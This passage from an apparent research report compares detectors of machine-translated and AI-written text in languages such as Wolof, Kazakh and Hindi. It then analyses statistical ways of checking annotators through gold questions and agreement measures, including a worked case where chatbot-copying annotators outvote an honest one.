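| English, OpenWHO | 63% | 69% | 33% | 80% |
| English, SMOL | 60% | 76% | 19% | 70% |
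| Spanish, EU documents | 37% | 67% | 34% | 72% |
| Spanish, OpenWHO | 42% | 76% | 26% | 82% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 38% | 72% | 4% | 98% |
| Afrikaans, SMOL | 37% | 71% | 7% | 95% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 38% | 70% | 29% | 75% |
| Swahili, SMOL | 44% | 62% | 40% | 64% |

On single sentences, the classifier wrongly flagged more than a third of human translations in every row, which is too many to support accusing an annotator. It did better on longer passages, probably because some signs of machine translation appear only in how sentences connect. But a customer's question about phone credit may be one sentence long, and the reasons that Wang and colleagues collected were only 10 to 50 words. A buyer could join several texts from one annotator, although unrelated questions don't connect the way sentences in a passage do.

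The two low-resource languages gave very different results. mDeBERTa made few mistakes on passages in Afrikaans, which is closely related to Dutch, but in Swahili it wrongly flagged 40% of the human passages from SMOL. XLM-R did much better on the Swahili passages, wrongly flagging 19% of the human ones and catching 87% of the machine translations. It did worse than mDeBERTa in Afrikaans, where it wrongly flagged 22% of the human passages. A buyer without reliable examples in the right language and style couldn't know which classifier to choose.

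For English and Spanish, the team also tested the classifiers on translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which had supplied training data. The detection rate was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than for translations by the four training models. That loss is moderate, but its size in Swahili and Afrikaans is unknown because the team used only the four training models there. Annotators are more likely to use Google Translate or a leading chatbot than any of those four.

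The loss may be larger. Yemanberhan and colleagues grouped machine translations from all four languages by an automatic quality score. On passages, mDeBERTa detected 88% of the low-quality translations but only 55% of the high-quality ones. Small free models often translate poorly into low-resource languages, but a cheating annotator can choose the best tool available, so the 98% for Afrikaans is probably too optimistic. XLM-R detected between 80% and 83% at every quality level, so its detection rate may fall less with better translations.

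Chatbots were bad at identifying machine translation. The team gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 the same task without examples, and they caught only 14% to 27% of the machine translations among the Swahili FLORES+ texts. A chatbot that labels nearly everything human will be right about most human text, which weakens Yemanberhan and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots reliably recognise human text. GPT-5 flagged 25% of the human translations in that set and 14% of the machine translations, so a text it flagged was less likely to be machine-translated than one picked at random. Showing the chatbots six labelled examples didn't consistently help.

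### When the human examples are machine-translated

All the false alarm rates above depend on the "human" examples being human. Yemanberhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out post-edited machine translation among theirs. Their trial also appears to have used the English side of SMOL as human translations. If so, those texts weren't translations, because Caswell and colleagues started from English when they made SMOL, and some weren't written by people, because a language model wrote the English for the longer documents.

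Many small languages have no professionally translated collection, so the obvious source of examples is the web. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. They could not tell directly who or what had translated each sentence, so they counted the languages it appeared in. A company may pay someone to translate a page into one other language, but a page that exists in eight or more is more likely to have been translated by software.

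Average quality fell as sentences appeared in more languages. Sentences in two languages averaged 74.5 on an automatic quality scale, while those in eight or more averaged 68.3. Low-resource languages had more of the widely copied material. The average translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages for the ten languages with the least data, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Much of this widely copied material looked like filler written in English to earn advertising money, such as six tips for new boat owners.

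The study by Thompson and colleagues is good but indirect evidence that machine translation dominates the translated text in many smaller languages. The quality scores come only from pairs of large languages, such as English and German. For the 36 languages with the least data, the researchers could not calculate what share of all web text had a translation. Among sentences with at least one translation, 57.1% appeared in three or more languages, but this doesn't mean that 57% of the web is machine-translated. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT, and the findings don't extend to languages that translation software didn't cover.

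Newer measurements are less alarming, though they count something narrower. In *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), fluent speakers of 23 languages read random samples from a huge filtered collection of web pages and marked texts as unnatural if they contained very obvious machine translation, long boilerplate or lists of search terms. The estimated share of unnatural texts was 0–5% in Yoruba, 2–8% in Asturian, 10–21% in French and 24–30% in Czech. One of the two Czech readers marked 34% of texts as unnatural and the other marked 1%. The figures therefore reflect the readers' standards as much as the web, and readers would not have marked fluent machine translation. A classifier in the project's previous release, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), labelled 3.3% of English documents as machine-translated.

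Wikipedia is not a safe alternative. *Emerging trends* (Church, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 51,019 of 56,492 Hausa Wikipedia pages (90%) linked to pages on the same subject in other languages. These links don't prove that the pages were translated, since two people can write separately about the same town. But Wikipedia offers a tool that combines machine translation with human editing, and more of its translation is out of English than into it. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran every non-English edition through filters designed for messy web pages. The filters removed much of the text, and the team found many systematic faults in the removed text.

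If a third of the "human" Wolof examples used to train a detector were really machine translations, the detector would learn to accept some machine-translated phrasing as normal, and it might classify an annotator's writing as unusual for being better Wolof than that found on the web. Testing the detector on more of the same text wouldn't reveal the fault, because the test labels would be wrong in the same way.

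Text written before any translation engine covered the language would be a safer source of human examples, but it may be scarce and unlike customer chats. Oepen and colleagues found that up to 25 of their smaller collections, many of them African, took more than half of their documents from biblical websites. A classifier trained on scripture as its human examples might flag a phone complaint as machine translation just because its language is modern.

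### Human translators and bilingual writers

Human translators also produce translationese, the traces that translation leaves in wording and sentence structure, so it remains a problem even when data is perfectly labelled. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate original writing from human translations, without using any machine-translated text. The German classifier learned, for example, that *auch* ("also") is more common in original German and *äußerst* ("extremely") in translations. It classified 99.8% of human texts correctly and flagged all of the texts that Gemini had translated into German as translations.

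A classifier like this detects translation in general, so it can't distinguish an annotator who used a chatbot from one who drafted in French and translated the text by hand. Many projects would accept the second annotator's work. Yemanberhan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing machine translations with human ones, but they have not tested their classifiers on original writing, which is what most annotators are supposed to produce.

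Results were weaker in Pashto, which has around 50 million speakers but few digital resources. The classifier was right on 87.5% of ten-sentence passages and flagged 83% of Gemini's translations. Valentini and colleagues took their original Pashto from Wikipedia, and suggest that some of those articles were translations.

Annotators can also avoid translation by asking a chatbot to write directly in the language. In German, the classifier flagged 60.2% of what Gemini wrote this way and 37.6% of what Llama wrote. The rates were lower in Pashto and Greek, possibly because the models had seen less translated text in those languages. A native German reader, one of the paper's authors, flagged none of Gemini's sentences in a small sample. Readers mostly notice odd words, which the models largely avoid. The classifier also detects small differences in how often common words appear. A text may therefore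 be machine-written even if a reviewer finds nothing strange in it.

Bilingual people are the hardest case, and none of these trials tested them separately. Someone in Dakar who speaks French at work may use the French words for "credit" and "number" in a Wolof message, or borrow a French turn of phrase, without translating anything. A classifier trained on formal Wolof could wrongly flag both habits as machine translation, and so penalise the everyday language the project was trying to collect. A fluent reader can often tell when a sentence uses Wolof words in a French structure rather than just borrowing a French noun, but a person who thinks in French may also write that way.

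Before using any detector, a buyer could have ten local speakers each write a customer's question under supervision, without translation tools, and run the detector on the ten questions. Three false alarms would be enough to abandon it. Even no false alarms would be weak reassurance, because a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of untranslated texts would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

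## Trials of AI-text detectors in low-resource languages

If an annotator asks a chatbot to write a customer's question directly in Wolof, a buyer has no translation to detect. General AI-text detectors try to recognise any chatbot writing. Like the tests for machine translation, they need text, so they can't check a bare choice between A and B. Their results in smaller languages range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and much of the difference comes from the detector's training and threshold.

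### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Perplexity combines these estimates. If the n tokens of a text had probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, then

Perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a language model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, these multiply to 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Chatbots favour likely words, so their texts usually have lower perplexity than human ones. Using a small Llama model on Czech texts, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found in *Different Time, Different Language* that perplexity was typically about 8.5 for texts by GPT-4o and 27 for published human writing.

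People also write predictable text, such as legal notices. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains that a sound test would divide the probability of a text if an AI wrote it by its probability if a person wrote it. Raw perplexity approximates only the first probability, so it makes careful, conventional prose look AI-written. Detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly correct for this by adjusting for how predictable that kind of text should be. Binoculars does so with a second, closely related language model.

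Classifiers for AI text, like those for machine translation, learn from labelled examples, here human and AI texts. Developers often build them on the same multilingual models, XLM-R and mDeBERTa. A classifier can use any difference between the two sets of examples, including accidental ones. In an extreme example from *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), a test on 1,882 Russian documents typically separated human from AI texts perfectly using only each document's source.

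Researchers often report such results as AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But a buyer also needs a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written, and a detector that ranks texts well can still misclassify many of them if the threshold is bad. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false alarm rates on English texts for GLTR, an early detector based on predictability. It flagged 99.3% of human texts with a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% with 0.75 and 0.05% with 0.95.

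A watermark would avoid much of this. The chatbot's developer builds a hidden statistical pattern into its word choices, and a matching test looks for it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that an honest writer's style doesn't affect such a test. But the test works only on text from chatbots whose developers add a watermark and let others test for it, and an annotator can use another chatbot.

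### From news articles to Hausa and Telugu

*MULTITuDE* (2023) was an early multilingual benchmark, with about 74,000 news texts in 11 languages. M4 (2024) covered seven languages, but most of its non-English texts came from a single kind of source. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 3.46 million texts in eight languages, from six kinds of source and four chatbots. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, an XLM-R classifier averaged an F1 score of 91 and Binoculars averaged 54. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a score of 100 means perfect detection. All eight of its languages are major commercial ones, such as Spanish and Arabic.

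Early tests in smaller languages used less varied text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Sani, Soy and colleagues (2025) trained a Hausa classifier that was right 99.23% of the time. Their human examples came from seven news outlets, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote all the AI articles from the same headlines. This shows that one chatbot's news writing is easy to recognise in Hausa, but a customer's complaint written with another chatbot might be much harder. In *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025) used 1,800 Urdu texts by humans and 1,800 by models including Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and Kimi. Their best classifier was right 91.26% of the time.

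In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-text detectors for Telugu, Hindi and Tamil still work under harder conditions. They collected 4,000 human texts per language from news, academic writing, film reviews and creative writing, and generated 4,000 more with each of GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2. They also altered AI texts in seven ways, such as adding misspellings, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into Chinese and back. The table gives F1 scores.

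| Language | Binoculars, ordinary texts | Binoculars, altered texts | XLM-R-Large, ordinary texts | XLM-R-Large, chatbot not in training | XLM-R-Large, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 82 | 61 | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Hindi | 73 | 27 | 96 | 97 | 61 |
| Tamil | 86 | 62 | 94 | 98 | 82 |

The trained classifier performed well on text from unfamiliar chatbots. Its Hindi score fell to 61 on altered texts, but its AUROC stayed above 0.99, so it still ranked AI texts above human ones almost every time. Most of the drop came from a classification threshold that no longer suited its outputs.

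These conditions are favourable for a detector. Every text had at least 400 tokens, far more than a short question about phone credit. Devalla and colleagues report a cutoff date of 2022 only for the human Tamil texts, so some of the Telugu and Hindi texts labelled human may be AI-written.

### Kazakh before and after calibration

The most thorough small-language trial, Ozaman's *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), covers Kazakh. Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages written before ChatGPT's release, from an encyclopedia, news sites, general web pages and student essays. Nine generators produced another 5,597 passages that were wholly or partly AI-written. Ozaman tested publicly downloadable detectors, predictability scores, and classifiers newly trained on Kazakh.

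In the table, "calibrated" means Ozaman set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate sample of human-written Kazakh text. The last column covers the four chatbots that also supplied the classifier's training texts.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | AI passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR, as downloaded | 81.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib, as downloaded | 59.3% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
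| Fakespot, as downloaded | 25.5% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| HC3, as downloaded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars with Qwen3-4B, calibrated | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Binoculars with Gemma-4-E2B, calibrated | 0.8% | 3.0% | 50.3% |
| mDeBERTa trained on Kazakh, default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100% |
| mDeBERTa trained on Kazakh, calibrated | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% |

The downloaded detectors were trained on English. TMR flagged a larger share of human passages than of AI ones. HC3 flagged nothing, so a test on human writing alone would have shown no errors. Even with thresholds calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the five English-trained detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) likewise call existing detectors "almost unusable" outside English and report that training in the target language worked best for Central European languages.

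The mDeBERTa classifier ranked Kazakh passages almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), so calibration removed most of its false alarms with little loss in detection. Calibration worked less well on short texts. The AI passages in the training data were shorter on average than the human ones, and the classifier apparently treated shortness as a sign of AI. After calibration, it flagged 1.0% of human excerpts and 67.5% of AI excerpts at a length of 50 words.

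Ozaman also checked the human passages by eye. In a random sample of 52, only 33 were sound Kazakh text. Most of the others were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation, a common problem with web text in smaller languages. The false alarm rates therefore apply to Kazakh as it appears online and may not match the rates for text written by a careful annotator.

### Where the errors come from

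Using the same formula, Binoculars detected half the Kazakh AI texts with one scoring model and almost none with another. A scoring model that models a language poorly assigns a low probability to nearly every word, whether a person or an AI wrote the text, so human and AI scores overlap. That probably explains why Qwen3-4B did no better than guessing. In a more controlled comparison, Ozaman scored texts with mGPT, an older multilingual model, before and after it received extra training in Kazakh. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.808 to 0.849, still well below the 0.931 that Binoculars reached with Gemma-4-E2B.

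Language models also split unfamiliar words into more pieces. A model might split the Wolof *jërëjëf* ("thank you") into five or six fragments, where an English word would be one. The later fragments may be easy to guess from the first few, so the detector's score partly measures spelling instead of the writer's choice of words. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on an 18-language version of the *MULTITuDE* data. Both largely failed outside English, especially in other scripts and in languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. The paper attributes this to word fragmentation making the probability estimates less stable.

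Classifiers have too few training examples. Ozaman's calibrated mDeBERTa detected at least 96.8% of passages from each global chatbot, including two absent from its training data, but only 47.1% from KazLLM and 62.7% from Sherkala, two models built for Kazakh. Adding their texts to the training data raised these rates to 76.5% and 80.0%. But at the default threshold, the retrained classifier flagged 82.2% of 50-word human excerpts as AI-written, probably because the Kazakh models' texts are short and closely resemble human writing.

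Dialect, mixed languages and unusual spelling can lead a detector either to flag human writing or to miss AI text. Detectors that score predictability count an unexpected word as a sign of human writing, so a Dakar writer who uses French nouns in a Wolof sentence might be less likely to trigger a false alarm. Smirnov found almost no false alarms on several kinds of non-standard English, including a mixture of Hindi and English. The same effect would help a cheat who asks a chatbot to include slang and a few misspellings.

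A classifier may behave unpredictably on writing unlike its training examples. Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin one, so Ozaman converted human and AI passages to the new alphabet. Of 20 detectors tested without adjustment for the new alphabet, 17 caught at most 0.5% of the converted AI texts, and the other three flagged between 15% and 85% of the human ones. Converting the texts back to Cyrillic before testing raised mDeBERTa's detection rate from zero to 99.0%. That worked because software had produced the Latin spelling by fixed rules. It might not work for Wolof messages, where people improvise, some using French spelling and some the official one.

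None of these trials shows what would happen with everyday Dakar Wolof. Devalla and colleagues, for example, discarded texts with more than 5% of their tokens in another script, which would remove many of the Hindi messages people send.

### Learners of English and other honest writers

The best-known evidence of unfair false alarms is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL English exam, and on 88 essays by American pupils aged about 14. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, apparently because their writers used a limited range of words. Schnell (2026) recounts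 in *Who Wrote This?* that the false alarm rate fell to 11.6% when the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays.

Al Ali and colleagues later repeated the comparison in Czech, but found that learners' essays had higher perplexity than those of native schoolchildren. Learners make mistakes in Czech's many word endings, and a misspelt ending is hard to predict. A commercial detector flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the children's. On the original English essays, it still flagged 23% of the TOEFL ones and none of the American ones.

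Despite the absence of bias in Czech, not every detector was reliable. Al Ali and colleagues also trained their own classifier, mostly on newspapers and magazines. It wrongly flagged 76% of essays by proficient learners and 66% of those by native speakers aged 16 to 18. Each group had only 29 essays, so the gap between them means little, but the error rates are high enough to make the classifier useless for either group.

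Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students. Most were more likely to flag essays by English learners, but only four showed a difference that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic papers that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by native-speaking editors raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but cut MAGE's from 17% to 8%.

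Smirnov argues that native speakers who write formally are most at risk of being falsely flagged. At its default threshold, one detector flagged 70% of formal student essays and 34% of *New York Times* journalism. Recalibrating it for one group of writers tended to cause false alarms for another. Smirnov found no training method that removed the false alarms without weakening detection of text from unfamiliar chatbots.

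These results are consistent with each other if the risk of being wrongly flagged depends on how predictable a person's writing is to a particular detector, and only indirectly on whether they are a native speaker. TOEFL candidates with a small vocabulary and polished essayists can both write predictably, while mistakes make Czech learners' writing harder to predict. Among Wolof annotators, a teacher who writes textbook Wolof might be wrongly flagged more often than a student who mixes in French.

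### What one flag is worth

A false alarm rate alone doesn't tell a manager how likely a flagged text is to be AI-written. That also depends on how common AI-written texts are. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 items are AI-written, and that a detector catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the honest ones. It will flag 60 of the 100 AI items and 135 of the 900 honest ones. Only 60 of the 195 flagged items, or about 31%, are AI-written. In general,

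Share of flags that are right = pC ÷ (pC + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of items that are AI-written, C is the share of those that the detector catches, and F is its false alarm rate.

When AI use is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Ozaman calculated this share for a case where 5% of Kazakh texts are AI-written. Only 6.9% of flags would be correct with the downloaded Fakespot detector, compared with 82.9% with the detector that Ozaman built and released, which combines a calibrated classifier with Binoculars. The 82.9% figure assumes a false alarm rate of 0.9%. The true rate could be as high as 2.7%, which would lower the figure to 62%.

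### Twenty texts from one annotator

A manager usually has many texts from each annotator and can count the flags across all of them. One flag among many texts is weak evidence. If a detector has a 15% false alarm rate and its errors are independent, 96% of honest annotators who submit 20 texts would have at least one flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect, in which detectors with very low false alarm rates on single essays had higher rates for applicants who submitted several.

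It would be better to investigate only annotators with many flags. With the same detector, an honest annotator would average 3 flags in 20 texts, and one who used a chatbot every time would average 12. A threshold of 8 flags would select 98% of the chatbot users and 0.6% of the honest annotators. If one annotator in ten is a chatbot user, about 95% of those investigated would be chatbot users, compared with 31% for a single flagged item.

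That calculation assumes the false alarms are independent, but the evidence from learners and formal writers suggests that some people's writing triggers them more often. Suppose the detector flags 60% of the texts by one honest annotator in ten, because of their style, and 10% of the texts by the other nine. The average false alarm rate is still 15%, but the manager would investigate 98% of the honest annotators with the frequently flagged style, and only about 53% of everyone investigated would be guilty. Collecting 200 texts from each person would only make the manager more certain about the wrong people, because an honest annotator with that style and a chatbot user would both have about 120 flagged.

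Counting flags also misses people who cheat only sometimes. An annotator who used a chatbot for a third of the texts would average 6 flags in 20 and reach 8 only about 23% of the time.

A manager can separate style from cheating by comparing an annotator's submitted texts with texts the same person wrote under supervision. If the detector flags 12 of 20 submitted texts and 12 of 20 supervised ones, it is probably reacting to the annotator's style. If it flags 12 submitted texts but only two supervised ones, the manager has reason to ask questions. A Wolof project with three annotators could collect the supervised texts in a few days.

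### A detector worth using

The Kazakh trial suggests how to build a useful detector. Its classifier was trained on human and AI texts in Kazakh, and Ozaman calibrated it on human writing it hadn't seen, with separate thresholds for short texts. On the data used for calibration, the released detector flagged 1.5% of human passages and caught 89% of AI passages from familiar chatbots. Ozaman considers these estimates less biased than the main test results, which influenced the choice of final design.

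Calibration needs more local writing than many projects have. Even with 391 human passages, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms could give anything from 0.4% to 2.6%. The sample should also come from the same task the detector will be used on. Kirichenko had the same models write Russian texts for the same tasks, and changing only the instructions shifted the scores of all four detection methods, three in one direction and one in the other. Wolof newspaper text would therefore be a poor guide to how a detector scores customers' questions. Writing aids that a project allows can also affect scores. Smirnov found that correcting the grammar of a learner's English essay raised its AI score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

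Even a well-calibrated detector can't justify a dismissal. Ozaman recommends treating a flag as "grounds for a conversation, never as proof". The outright ban on detectors for some of OpenAI's reviewers is stricter. A manager could ask how the annotator wrote the text and whether they used dictation or a spelling tool, then have them write a similar text on a call. Asking an expert to judge the flagged text is a poor substitute. In a study by Stowe and colleagues, experts judging whether English texts were AI-written were right between 45% and 53% of the time.

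## Statistical theory: checking annotators by their agreement with one another

When annotators only choose between A and B and write no text, a buyer can check them by comparing their choices with known answers or with other annotators' choices. Most of the theory behind these comparisons assumes a large pool of annotators who make mistakes independently. Both assumptions may fail in a small-language project.

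### Gold questions

Suppose an annotator reads a share e of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. On gold questions with obvious answers, the chance of being right is

e + (1 − e) ÷ 2

An annotator who reads half of the comparisons and guesses the rest will score 75% on average. If a buyer mixes in ten gold questions and requires at least eight correct answers, someone who always guesses passes 5.5% of the time, and someone who reads half passes 53%.

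More gold questions help, but less than they would if annotators' effort were fixed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses annotators who earn a bonus for passing and adjust their effort to the test. With fixed effort, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But once a long test reliably passes anyone comfortably above the mark, annotators can ease off until they are only just above it. The uncertainty then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 to 100 gold questions divides it by about 2.4.

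The form of payment also affects how much extra checking helps. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a company loses because it can't observe quality directly. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the loss falls at the same slow rate. If pay rises in proportion to the score, the loss falls as 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter.

The same paper proposes a check that avoids using an answer key, because an expert and an honest annotator may prefer different answers. The buyer tests whether annotators are consistent with themselves, for instance by showing them some comparisons twice. This works even with a single annotator, and someone who clicks at random will repeat their choice only half the time. But an annotator who copies a chatbot will look very consistent if the chatbot gives the same answer each time.

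Gold questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, Liu, Cai and their co-authors compared ordinary-looking gold questions with obvious ones that told annotators which option to select. The ordinary-looking ones separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better. The team had chosen these by taking the comparisons on which a reward model was most certain. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

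Comparisons that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so gold questions chosen this way would miss an annotator who copies a chatbot's answers. Better gold questions for Wolof would be comparisons on which fluent readers agree but which popular chatbots get wrong. The buyer would need new ones as chatbots improve.

### Cohen's kappa

Without an answer key, a buyer can measure how often two annotators agree, but some agreement is luck. If both choose A 80% of the time without reading anything, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

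κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those two annotators actually agreed on 84% of comparisons, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For graded preferences, researchers often use a weighted kappa that squares the size of each disagreement, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

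Kappa can't show why two annotators agree.

### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true answers from conflicting records, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Researchers have since used their model widely to combine crowdsourced labels. It treats the correct answer as hidden and gives every annotator their own error rates. For M annotators choosing between A and B, the probability of a particular set of choices x₁ to x_M is

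P(x₁, …, x_M) = π × P(x₁ | A) × … × P(x_M | A) + (1 − π) × P(x₁ | B) × … × P(x_M | B)

Here π is the share of comparisons in which A is really better, and P(x₁ | A) is the probability that the first annotator makes choice x₁ when A is better. A computer usually starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's choices, and estimates each annotator's error rates from it. It then works out the probable answers again, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

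Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if annotators' errors are independent given the truth. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the model's key assumption. Anyone using the method also needs some reason to believe that annotators do better than chance, as *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) notes. Otherwise, the data would fit equally well if everybody were usually wrong.

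A simpler version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, gives each annotator a single accuracy. If the buyer shows the answers in random order, the calculation for three annotators fits on one line. Let c₁₂ be the share of comparisons on which annotators 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ the same way. Then

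Accuracy of annotator 1 = ½ + ½ × √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃)

If three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent, annotators 1 and 2 will agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and from these the formula recovers annotator 1's accuracy of 90% without using any known right answers.

The agreement rate between two annotators isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. If they agree on 70% of comparisons, each could be right about 82% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 70% of the time.

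### What the size of the pool allows

Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the general limit for medical tests, which also give yes-or-no answers and often cannot be checked against a perfect test. The same counting applies to annotators. Two annotators can produce four patterns of choices (AA, AB, BA and BB). Because the shares of these patterns add up to 100%, only three are independent, while the full model has five unknowns (π and two error rates for each annotator).

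| Annotators per comparison | Independent frequencies | Unknowns | Frequencies to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | none (2 short) |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | none (2 short) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

Three annotators' labels give just enough information to solve the model, with none left to test whether their errors are independent. Allowing two annotators' errors to be correlated adds at least one more unknown, so the model again cannot be solved without outside information.

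Lewis and Torgerson also describe a design that uses only two tests but needs two groups of patients with different rates of disease. The two groups give six frequencies for six unknowns. A buyer with two annotators could imitate this design by showing the stronger model's answer first in one batch and second in another. Each annotator's error rates would have to stay the same in both batches, and their errors would still have to be independent.

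Medical researchers can sometimes give biological reasons for assuming that tests are independent. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a typhoid study in Nairobi, argued that its three tests targeted different antibodies or antigens. Two annotators who consult the same chatbot are less independent, because they can both repeat its errors.

A fourth annotator provides spare frequencies for checking the model, but these may not reveal who is copying. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to err together. They fitted the model that assumes independence and applied three standard checks. The checks identified the linked pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two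 unlinked tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate the share of true cases that the linked tests caught, typically by about nine percentage points. A manager who relied on these checks to find copying could easily accuse the wrong two annotators.

### One honest annotator and two copiers

Suppose a Wolof project has three annotators who all judge every comparison. One is honest and right 85% of the time. The other two secretly copy the same chatbot, which is right 65% of the time and always gives them both the same answer. The honest annotator's errors are independent of the chatbot's.

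The two copiers form a majority on every comparison, so the majority is always the chatbot. The honest annotator agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.605

| | Honest annotator | Each copier |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 85% | 65% |
| Agreement with the majority | 60.5% | 100% |
| Average kappa with the other two | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy estimated by the one-coin formula | 60.5% | 100% |

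Every measure based on agreement ranks the honest annotator last. The formula fails because the copiers never disagree, and it can fit that result only by estimating that both are always right. The estimates fit the data exactly, so more comparisons wouldn't expose the mistake. A manager who trusted the estimates would dismiss the honest annotator and keep labels that are right 65% of the time.

Adding honest annotators helps slowly. With three honest annotators and two copiers, a copier still agrees with the rest of the pool 70.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an honest annotator. With a fourth honest annotator, the honest annotators agree with the rest slightly more often than the copiers do, at 68.9% compared with 68.4%. That pool has six people, and few of the small-language projects described so far had that many judging the same items.

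The result depends on the chatbot being less accurate than the honest annotator. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the copied labels would be more accurate than the honest annotator's, but the buyer would still be paying three people for only two independent sets of labels.

### Filtering for agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.857 for 8,063 comparisons in 13 common languages. This figure covers only the labels left after filtering. Each comparison had three to five judgements, and the filter kept the three closest, provided they were within two points of each other. Both companies that supplied annotators took steps to enforce the project's ban on chatbots.

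This kind of filtering raises kappa however the annotators made their choices. If three annotators clicked at random on the project's scale, which runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, their kappa would be zero. If the buyer then dropped every comparison with a gap of more than two points, 28% would remain, with a weighted kappa of 0.76 or 0.83, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point or two. With five random annotators, every comparison would pass, because at least three always favour the same answer and judgements that favour the same answer can't differ by more than two points.

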